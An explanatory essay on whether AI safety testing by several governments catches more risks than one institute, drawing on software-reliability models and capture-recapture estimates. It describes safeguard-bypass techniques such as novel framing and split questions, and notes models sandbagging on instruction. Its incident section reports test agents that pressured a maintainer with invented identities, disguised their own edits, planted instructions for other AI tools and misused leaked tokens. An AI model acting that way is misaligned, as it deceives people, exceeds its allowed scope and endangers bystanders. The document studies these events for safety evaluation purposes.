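# Whether safety testing by several governments catches AI risks that one national institute would miss

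## Which governments test AI models, and what their tests can find

Since late 2023, several governments have employed scientists to test advanced AI models, the large systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell. The scientists look for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and for weaknesses in the safeguards developers place on those abilities. Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, done before a model's release, while the developer can still change it.

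In the autumn of 2024, two government institutes, one American and one British, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic is based in California, so the United States is its host state, meaning the country where a developer has its base and whose government can order or press it to act. An American institute was therefore the natural one to test the model. The British team's involvement raises the question of whether a competent American team with enough time would have found everything the British team found. The same question arises each time another government sets up an institute. Since American companies build most of the leading models, it is mostly a question about what other countries' tests add to American ones.

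### The institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed on 14 February 2025. Its job is to give the government a scientific understanding of what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong with it. By its own account, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury (2026) announced an additional £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*.

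The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration founded it after a 2023 executive order as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), within NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows American science policy, the administration also made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and by October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Besides testing American models, the centre is supposed to defend their makers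 against other countries' rules. NIST lists among the centre's duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, put the budget of the American centre, CAISI, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The budget figure probably understates the resources available to American testers. According to NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, specialists from other agencies may take part in the centre's evaluations and give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the tests can take place in classified settings. One well-run institute in the host state is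 still a useful baseline for comparison, but it does not describe the present situation, in which the host state's institute has a much smaller budget than the British one.

Other countries also have institutes. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network. Since late 2025 its full name has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run shared exercises, but each government still has to arrange its own access to unreleased models. Countries without a strong team may soon be able to get help from the UK's. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that he was opening UK AISI's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the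 sand*).

### How testers get hold of a model

A government cannot test an AI model before deployment unless the developer shares the model early. So far, the American and British institutes have relied on agreements with developers to get this access.

The British and American governments began by working with each other. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a plan for US AISI to collaborate closely with the British institute in suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

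In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that, according to a spokesperson who spoke to Axios, the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with UK AISI at the same time, Fox Business reported in *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

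Developers sign all of these agreements by choice. The framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models, which the White House finalised in August 2026, is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The American centre has little basis in law. In June 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would establish it by statute and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). Without such a statute, an administration can rename or redirect the centre largely as it likes, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice.

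Britain has no more power than the United States to compel AI companies to accept testing. In November 2026 Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by UK AISI, but did not require them to accept it. British access to models can also depend on the goodwill of the US government, not just that of the companies. The Cabinet Office (2026) confirmed in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers "and the US Government".

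The European Union is the exception because it can require developers to give it access to their models, while the British and American institutes rely on voluntary agreements. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer has met its duties under the Act or to investigate a risk on a European scale. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. It has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026, including against American developers that sell in Europe. But the AI Office also needs people who know what to look for, and a legal right to examine models does not by itself provide them.

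### What the testers do with it

Most of the institutes' work falls into three kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. UK AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, which its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains. The testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system. They give the model software tools and let it work through the steps of a break-in, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. Because a program can check for the flag, the testers can run many exercises at different levels of difficulty and compare models. Capability evaluations also let an institute track the whole field over time. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent models whose weights anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been four to seven months earlier.

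In a safeguard test, testers try to get past a model's protections so they can report weaknesses. If the model refuses to help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, for example, a tester might rephrase the request as a line spoken by a character in a novel, or split it into several harmless-looking questions, and record which version gets an answer. The developer can use that record to strengthen the protections.

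A model's safeguards can distort tests of its capabilities. If the model refuses to discuss a subject, an evaluator using the public version may be measuring its refusals rather than its ability. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Another government's institute that gets only the public version has to break the safeguards before it can measure the model's capabilities, and a low score might mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it refused to answer.

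The remaining kind of test examines how a model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. This matters most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. A tester might give an agent a routine office task in a simulated company and watch whether it stays within the accounts and machines its instructions cover. Testers need to check the steps as well as the result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods would check only whether the booking was correct, but the agent could have made a huge mistake along the way, which a tester would find only by reading through every step.

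The institutes usually have little time to test a model before its release, which limits how thorough they can be. UK AISI's *Early lessons* describes a pilot scheme with three levels of effort. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are surprising or worrying, staff spend another week or two devising their own attacks and trying to draw out the model's best performance. If the model shows a large jump in ability, outside experts spend several weeks on it, sometimes followed by trials that compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The scheme is sensible, but if the automated tests miss a problem, staff won't go on to the more thorough ones. UK AISI itself raised this as an open question.

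### Why no test can clear a model

Tests can find dangers in an AI model but cannot prove that it has none. UK AISI judged the science too young for an independent evaluator to certify a model as safe.

A model has no fixed limit of ability for testers to measure, because users can make it better at a task by wording the request differently, training it further on examples, or connecting it to other software. A criminal group with six months and a clever programmer may get more out of a model than a government team got in two weeks. UK AISI found that a model's performance can differ greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the others. Experts who probe a model by hand can go deeper than automated tests, but their time is expensive, and they usually try each scenario only once. For the worst dangers, such as a model helping to cause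 a mass-casualty attack, testers cannot run the real experiment. They use safer stand-ins and have to argue that these resemble the real thing. UK AISI also raised the possibility that someone could manipulate future systems into deliberately failing particular tests.

All of these can produce a miss, a real danger or flaw that a test fails to find. Because even a competent institute can miss something, another government's tests can do more than add reassurance. Their detection value is the extra real dangers that come to light because one more evaluator tested. Tests can also report dangers that aren't real. Automatic graders make mistakes, and a model can look more capable than it is if the testers tune it on the same tasks that they later score. A second institute that reports a problem the first did not report may therefore have caught a miss or made an error of its own.

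### Finding a problem and telling someone

After an institute finds a problem, it still has to decide whom to tell, and the audiences can be quite different.

An institute usually reports its findings to the developer first, since only the developer can repair the model before release. The American agreements rely heavily on this, and the May 2026 announcement mentions "driving voluntary product improvements". The institute may also brief other parts of its own government, or a partner abroad. Institutes do not always inform the public. UK AISI did so in November 2026, when it published a letter to the prime minister on AI risks in general. It wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

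Finding problems is different from reporting them. An institute can be excellent at finding problems and still do little good if it tells nobody who can act. A second institute that finds nothing new may be useful because it can disclose problems that the first is not free to disclose. The evidence is also limited because outsiders can count only published findings. If a British team running a second test finds a flaw and tells the developer in private, and the developer fixes it within a week, the test has done what its supporters hope for but left no public trace. A test that finds nothing often leaves no public trace either.

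People tend to hold one of three views on what testing by a second or third government adds. One is that several testers find more than one does, because teams with different skills and methods overlook different things. Another is that repeated tests are mainly a burden, because they take developers' and institutes' time and money to relearn what the first tester already knew. The third is that a foreign tester is mainly valuable as a safeguard in case the host government, for political reasons, weakens its own institute or stops it from speaking.

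## The case that several governments find more than one

Those who expect several governments to find more dangers than one argue that there are far more ways to word a request or equip a model than any team can try before a release. Each team looks first in the areas its members know, so hackers and biologists testing the same model will probably find different problems.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 AI systems, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Some vulnerabilities are harder to find than others. In one pair of models released six months apart, breaking the safeguards of one took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking those of the other.

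A second team can also improve measurements of a model's abilities, because the scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. AISI found that the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a set of programming problems by almost 40%. If two institutes build their own scaffolds, the higher score better indicates what a determined criminal could achieve.

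In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute saw "immense and compound value" in approaching the problem "from multiple angles and perspectives". It was mainly comparing outside evaluators with developers' own testers, so the statement doesn't show how much a second government adds to the first. But the Institute also points out that state evaluators can use national-security information when they design tests. That point also applies to a second government, because the British and American governments probably each know things about attackers that the other doesn't.

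In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) argued more directly for testers from several countries. Most of the outside evaluators they listed had strong ties to the companies whose models they tested, which could lead them to neglect some risks. They expected evaluators from different countries to bring different concerns, testing practices and attitudes to risk, and cited an analysis of 213 national AI strategies from 54 countries that found wide variation in priorities. They also wanted a consortium to divide up the work, so that evaluators would not concentrate on one risk, such as deception, and leave others unstudied, such as whether AI concentrates power. But they wrote before the British and American institutes had tested any model together. Differences between national strategies are also only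 indirect evidence about testing, because governments with very different strategies can still employ testers who try the same attacks.

### When a second tester helps

The benefit of a second tester depends on how often the two testers miss the same things. Suppose Institute A misses a share q₁ of a model's real flaws and Institute B misses a share q₂. If their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is q₁ × q₂. Usually they will be related, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is often hard for another. The correlation, r, measures this. It is 0 when A's failure to find a flaw tells us nothing about whether B will find it, and 1 when A and B miss exactly the same flaws. The share that both miss is:

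q₁q₂ + r × √(q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂))

The part before the plus sign is what two unrelated testers would both miss, and the rest is what shared blind spots add. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a formula of the same form for the chance that two computer programs fail on the same input.

If each institute misses 40% of the flaws, the results are as follows.

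| Correlation (r) | Missed by both | Found by at least one | Added by the second institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% | 12% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

In the bottom row, B is as competent as A and works just as hard, but it catches no flaws that A misses. A much weaker institute can be useful if it works differently. If B misses 70% of the flaws but its misses are unrelated to A's, the two together miss 28%. An institute as good as A, with a correlation of 0.5, would give the same result. A small country's institute could therefore make a real contribution, as long as it doesn't simply copy a larger one's methods.

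The second institute also matters more, relative to the first, when testing is poor. Suppose each institute misses 90% of the flaws and their misses are unrelated. Out of 100 flaws, the first finds 10 and the second adds nine, which nearly doubles the total. If each misses only 10%, the first finds 90 and the second again adds nine, which raises the total by 10%. AI testing is still immature, and that is a reason to have more testers.

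False alarms add up too. Suppose two institutes look at 100 suspicious behaviours, of which 20 are real dangers and 80 are harmless. Each institute recognises 60% of the real dangers and wrongly reports 10% of the harmless behaviours, and their errors are unrelated. Institute A alone gives the developer 12 real dangers and eight false alarms. If the developer acts on everything that either institute reports, it gets about 17 real dangers and 15 false alarms. If it acts only on what both report, it gets about one false alarm but only about seven of the 20 real dangers.

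The argument for a second tester is strongest for safeguard tests, because the developer can quickly check each report and discard the false alarms. If a tester finds a sentence that gets a model to give forbidden instructions, the developer can type in the same sentence and see the result. A claim that a model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon is much harder to check safely.

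### A second institute or more work by the first

Even if a second institute finds flaws that the first missed, the first might have found them with more time and money. It's fairer to compare the second institute's work with another round of testing by the first.

Suppose half of a model's flaws appear in hacking tasks and half appear in conversations about laboratory work. In one testing campaign, Institute A finds 60% of the hacking flaws and 10% of the laboratory flaws. Institute B's rates are the reverse.

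| Testing | X flaws found | Y flaws found | All flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one campaign | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| A, two campaigns | 84% | 19% | 51.5% |
| A and B, one campaign each | 64% | 64% | 64% |

Only 40% of the X flaws are left for A's second campaign, which finds 60% of them. It finds just 10% of the remaining Y flaws, which now make up most of the flaws left. B does much better with the same effort because it is good at finding the flaws A tends to miss. The example favours A by assuming that it makes a fresh attempt each time. If A ran exactly the same tests again, it would find almost nothing new.

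If B had the same strengths as A, the two institutes together would find 51.5% of the flaws, the same as A working twice. B also needs to be reasonably good at what A does badly. If B found 10% of the X flaws and only 30% of the Y flaws, the pair would find 50.5%, slightly less than A would find by working twice. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where pairing the best method with a very different but much less reliable one can be worse than using the best method for both programs.

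These sums don't require B to be foreign. The host state could hire B's specialists into Institute A, and the enlarged institute would also find 64%. This is probably the best reply to the argument for several governments. But to hire the right people, A has to know what it is bad at, and it can learn little about that from flaws it has never found. Similarly, Littlewood and colleagues observe that engineers choosing between programming methods seldom know the methods' strengths and weaknesses. A separate institute, with different managers and a different history, may happen to fill a gap that A didn't know it had, though it may also have the same gap.

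### Whether separate teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers have been asking a similar question since the 1970s. For programs that must almost never fail, such as those that help fly aircraft, they can improve safety through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and all the versions run together and the majority result is used. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and describes the cost of writing several versions as a major obstacle. The method also depends on the teams making different mistakes.

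In the best-known test of that assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program from the same specification (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it counted as finished. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

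Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer in more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Given each program's failure rate, unrelated failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed at once in two cases.

In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so they weren't explained by students at the same university learning the same bad habits. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. They hadn't copied from each other and the specification was clear, but they had the same gap in their knowledge of geometry. Experience didn't prevent shared faults either, since the program by the most experienced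 real-time programmer had several in common with others.

This result is a reason to doubt that two government institutes will have different blind spots just because they are in different countries. However, it comes from only one experiment, with short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson warned that it might not extend to other programs. The experiment was also controversial, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some supporters of N-version programming of misrepresenting the work. AI testers also have more opportunity to differ than the student programmers did, because testers choose many of their own tests, while the students all had to solve the same problem.

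The experiment also gave some support for using several versions. Knight and Leveson calculated how reliable the programs would be in groups of three that decided by majority vote. According to Littlewood and colleagues, these groups were on average ten times as reliable as the single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. In another experiment they describe, which used professional programmers, adding a second version prevented about 70% of the first version's failures. Having more than one team was useful in these experiments even though separate teams made many of the same mistakes.

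Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation of why teams that never communicate still fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely to fail on it as well. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never occur in practice. Otherwise, the chance that both fail is:

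(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Difficulty here means the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The same formula explains why A's second campaign was disappointing. A misses 40% of X flaws and 90% of Y flaws, or 65% on average. If every flaw were equally hard for A, two campaigns would miss 0.65², or about 42%. The variance in difficulty adds about 6 percentage points, so the two campaigns miss 48.5%.

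The penalty can be much larger when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which almost all inputs are easy and a few are very hard. A single program fails about 58 times in 10,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 30,000 cases, but they fail together about once in 270. A dangerous flaw that hardly any method can detect would have the same effect on AI testers. Each institute could have a good overall record, yet adding more institutes would do little to expose that flaw.

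Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in roughly the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for another. Different methods reduce the chance that programs fail together. In principle, two programs can even fail together less often than if their failures were independent. This is true of A and B in the example above, where 36% of the flaws are missed by both, compared with about 42% if their misses were unrelated.

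It would be rash to expect this in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Still, another institute is more likely to help if it deliberately uses different methods than if it simply works in a different place. Littlewood and Miller also showed that, other things being equal, it's best to spread the work evenly over the available methods when only one attempt has to succeed. If governments can fund five campaigns and have three equally good methods, they should use two of the methods twice and one once, instead of using one method three times.

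### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Comparing what two testers found can also give a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second group and count how many are marked. If most are, the population is probably small. Researchers began applying the method to software faults in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

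Suppose Institute A reports 12 flaws, Institute B reports 10, and 4 appear on both lists. B therefore found a third of A's flaws. If B also found a third of all flaws, there are about 30 in total. The two institutes have found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain undiscovered. A single institute can't make this estimate because it has no second list to compare with its own.

With so few flaws, the estimate is sensitive to small changes. It would be 40 if three flaws were on both lists and 24 if five were. Researchers often use a slightly different formula, given in *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which adds one to each number before multiplying and dividing, then subtracts one from the result. Here it gives about 28.

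The method also requires that the set of flaws stays the same, that someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw, that the two lists are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. AI tests could violate any of these conditions. A developer may repair some flaws before the second institute starts. The institutes may describe one flaw so differently that it looks like two, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

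Correlated misses usually make the estimate too low. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, half of type X and half of type Y, and two institutes both have A's strengths. Each finds 35 flaws, and on average 18.5 of them are the same, so the method estimates a total of about 66. Together the institutes have found about 51, so they would think that 15 remained when the real number was almost 50. If the institutes have opposite strengths, they find 64 flaws between them but share only six, and the estimate rises to about 204. The more effective pair would therefore appear to have missed far more flaws than the other pair, although it had missed fewer.

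With only two lists, we can't tell which of these errors has occurred. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that at least three sources are needed to test whether they are independent. Even three may not be enough for a good estimate. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and that it substantially underestimated the number of faults. An overlap between British and American findings would therefore be weak evidence about how many flaws remain. A third or fourth capable institute would make such comparisons much more informative.

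### What British and American testers have in common

The value of a second institute depends on r, and there are several reasons to think r is well above zero for Britain and the United States.

Institutes can use the same public benchmarks, which are sets of test problems that anyone can download. UK AISI's *Trends Report* includes results from a public programming benchmark. If American testers rely on the same one, both teams will miss whatever it leaves out. UK AISI also has private questions, including more than 280 each in chemistry and biology. Private tests are more likely to reveal something another institute missed, as long as the institutes don't share them.

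Institutes can also use the same software. UK AISI writes its tests with Inspect, a program it created and made freely available to other evaluators. Inspect connects models to tools, runs the tests and helps grade the answers. If it handled a tool badly or graded certain answers incorrectly, every institute that used it in the same way would get the same wrong result. This seems less worrying than shared tests, because two teams can use the same software to test for different things.

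Few people know how to test advanced models, and many of them learned the work in the same places. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that these people often know each other, and that the companies' access arrangements favoured evaluators who already had personal connections. Two institutes that recruit from the same few laboratories will probably hire people who know similar attacks and have similar ideas about which dangers matter. The institutes could then make the same mistakes even when working separately, as the students in Virginia and California did.

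Limited access to the models may be the most serious problem, because better testers can't fully make up for it. Since access is voluntary, the developer decides which version the institutes see, what they may do with it and how long they have. If the developer gives both institutes an early version and adds a dangerous feature later, neither can find the problem before release. Backup systems in machines can fail together in a similar way. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system that was supposed to keep working if one part failed. Negotiating separately could help if one government obtained a later version or more time than the other.

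The model could also mislead both institutes by deliberately performing badly on tests. UK AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but in its research on models released up to October 2025, it saw no evidence of models attempting it unprompted. If a model learned to recognise tests in general, it could mislead two institutes as easily as one.

Cooperation between governments can make these problems worse. When institutes exchange staff, methods and test questions, each becomes better at its job, but they also become more alike. In the formula, q₁ and q₂ fall while r rises, so the number of risks that both miss could rise or fall. The institutes could keep more of the benefit if each chose its own attacks and tested separately before they compared results, much as Knight and Leveson kept their students from discussing the task.

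## The case against repeating tests in several countries

Critics of repeated testing can accept that a second institute will usually find something the first one missed. They object that a second test uses people, computing and developers' time that could have gone into testing something else, and that it gives one more organisation a dangerous model to keep secure. They would prefer governments to rely on one capable institute, or to agree on who tests what.

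### Testing one model twice or two models once

Suppose four companies release models in the same month, each model has 100 flaws, and two institutes have time to test two models each. Suppose also that one institute finds 60% of a model's flaws and two find 72%, because their misses are moderately correlated. The institutes will find 144 flaws if they both test the same two models and leave the others untested, but 240 if they split the four models between them. Repeating the tests would be better only if a flaw in the two models tested twice did more than five times as much harm as a flaw in the other two.

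Repeating a test on one of the most capable models could easily be worth more than testing an ordinary model for the first time. A flaw in the safeguards of the world's best hacking model matters far more than the same flaw in a mediocre one, and in its first year UK AISI focused mainly on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. The case against repeating tests is therefore weaker for the few most capable models than for the many ordinary releases that might otherwise get no government test.

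Trained testers are scarce, and many governments now want them. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to the British and American ones, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If they all try to build complete teams of hackers, chemists and biologists, they will compete for many of the same people, and several may end up with teams too small to find risks that are hard to detect.

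Splitting a computing budget between institutes can also make tests worse. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. If two institutes each had half the budget, both might wrongly report that a model cannot complete an attack, when one institute with the whole budget would have seen it succeed.

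### The developer's time

Every institute also needs the developer's help. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it planned to review its arrangements with outside testers, including how it agrees on the scope of a test, how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, what isolation, password and monitoring practices it expects, when a test must stop, and how testers report accidents. A developer has to settle most of this separately with each institute, probably using some of the same engineers who are preparing the release.

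Thurnherr (2025) worried in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that companies would face "a complex web of divergent AISI expectations", and argued that institutes could reduce the burden by aligning their methods. But neither Thurnherr nor OpenAI estimated the time or money involved. UK AISI's published estimates of how long testing takes cover the weeks the institute spends, but not the developer's time.

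OpenAI called independent testing important and didn't ask for fewer testers. It planned to bring national institutes, private evaluators and other developers together to improve shared practices. If these groups agreed on one set of security rules, each additional institute would create less work for a developer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was the best nation to lead on global AI regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He may prefer one leading government to many, but his remark wasn't about repeated tests.

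Time before a release is probably scarcer than money. If two institutes each need three weeks and one has to wait for the other, the developer must either allow six weeks or give the second institute less time than it needs. One institute seems to have had to wait for another in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cites reports that the White House asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The companies launched the models on 22 September. Britain's AI minister later announced that UK AISI would be able to test models before release.

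Institutes can avoid waiting for one another by testing at the same time, which saves weeks but requires the developer to answer two sets of questions at once. The Star reported that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing when the model was announced in the spring of 2026, and that the institute released its findings six days later.

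Contradictory advice could burden developers more than repeated questions. One institute might urge a developer to make its model refuse more questions about viruses, while another finds that the refusals already prevent hospital laboratories from using it. Thurnherr also feared that large differences between countries would encourage developers to move to those with the weakest standards. For now, if the British and American institutes disagree, a developer can ignore one of them, since both only give advice. It would be harder to ignore the European Commission, which can impose fines.

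### More places for a leak

Criminals and rival states would like access to unreleased models, and each additional institute that tests one adds to the risk of a leak. As an illustration, if each institute had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the leaks were unrelated, the chance of at least one would be about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten. The least careful institute may account for much of the risk.

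Thurnherr pointed out that test results and methods can be dangerous even if the model stays secret. Criminals who read that a model is unexpectedly good at one kind of attack learn what to use it for. Testers often have to work out how to draw a dangerous ability out of a model before they can measure it, and someone else could use the same technique to misuse the model.

In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through an outside contractor, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) attributed the access to a chain of breaches at third parties. No government tester was responsible, so the case shows only that an outside organisation with access can become a route for unauthorised users. In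 late 2025, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, held workshops on secure outside access with Google's support. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on these workshops and separate consultations, which together involved 39 experts.

A leak from a careless ninth or tenth institute could also make the first two less effective. Access is mostly voluntary, so developers can respond to a leak by sharing less with the other institutes too. Thurnherr warned that a government institute might not know what to ask for once a company had decided to withhold information.

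### The accident at UK AISI

Some tests can harm people who have nothing to do with them. In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for AI agents to attack. It tested seven models in 122 runs. The agents had to break into three connected simulated systems and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the agents' instructions identified the networks they could attack and named several off-limits systems.

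The testers had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents access to the open internet to let them download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes both choices as common practice in such tests.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring picked up data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon discovered that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, but the agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July.

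The institute eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

A single Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the actions in one long effort. It researched the software project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the harmful code. After someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look innocent. It also tried to persuade real people to run harmful code and planted instructions for other people's AI coding tools to follow. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved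 real accounts and services outside the test, and one used an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

The person reviewing the code refused to approve it. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that some actions had limited effects outside the test. It said the margin was sometimes narrow because alert people, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the agents.

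UK AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, it set up the instructions wrongly, so the task seemed to have no solution within the rules. It didn't tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or how they could use the internet, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed those instructions. It also had no system designed to monitor the runs live. But some agents went outside the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI could not establish when the agents recognised that they were dealing with the real world, or how far they treated it all as part of the exercise.

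UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests in response to the incident, and it published its account on 4 August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the institute had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed tests and the systems they run on. It could then resume most of its evaluations, about two months after the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests.

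Agents went outside the limits in about 8% of all runs, and in 21% of runs with Mythos 5. If another government had repeated the exercise with the same setup, it would have exposed more strangers to the same danger. The percentages are a poor forecast of how often agents would have gone outside the limits in that repeat, because later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

Private testers have had accidents too. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told agents they had no internet access when they did. In one exercise, the imaginary target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four occurred in tests built by one outside partner, which had also left the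 internet connected by mistake.

These accidents are a good reason not to repeat tests that give a capable agent hacking tools, reduced safeguards and a possible route to the internet, but hardly a reason to avoid a second set of written chemistry questions. Testers can also make the dangerous tests safer. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In September 2026, it reported on whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attempt the same kind of attack on shared software, this time using simulations.

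### When a backup makes things less safe

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, made a more general argument against adding backups in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He gave several reasons why more guards might not make nuclear facilities safer. A new guard could be a thief or help one. Guards may each pay less attention because they expect the others to notice an intruder. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

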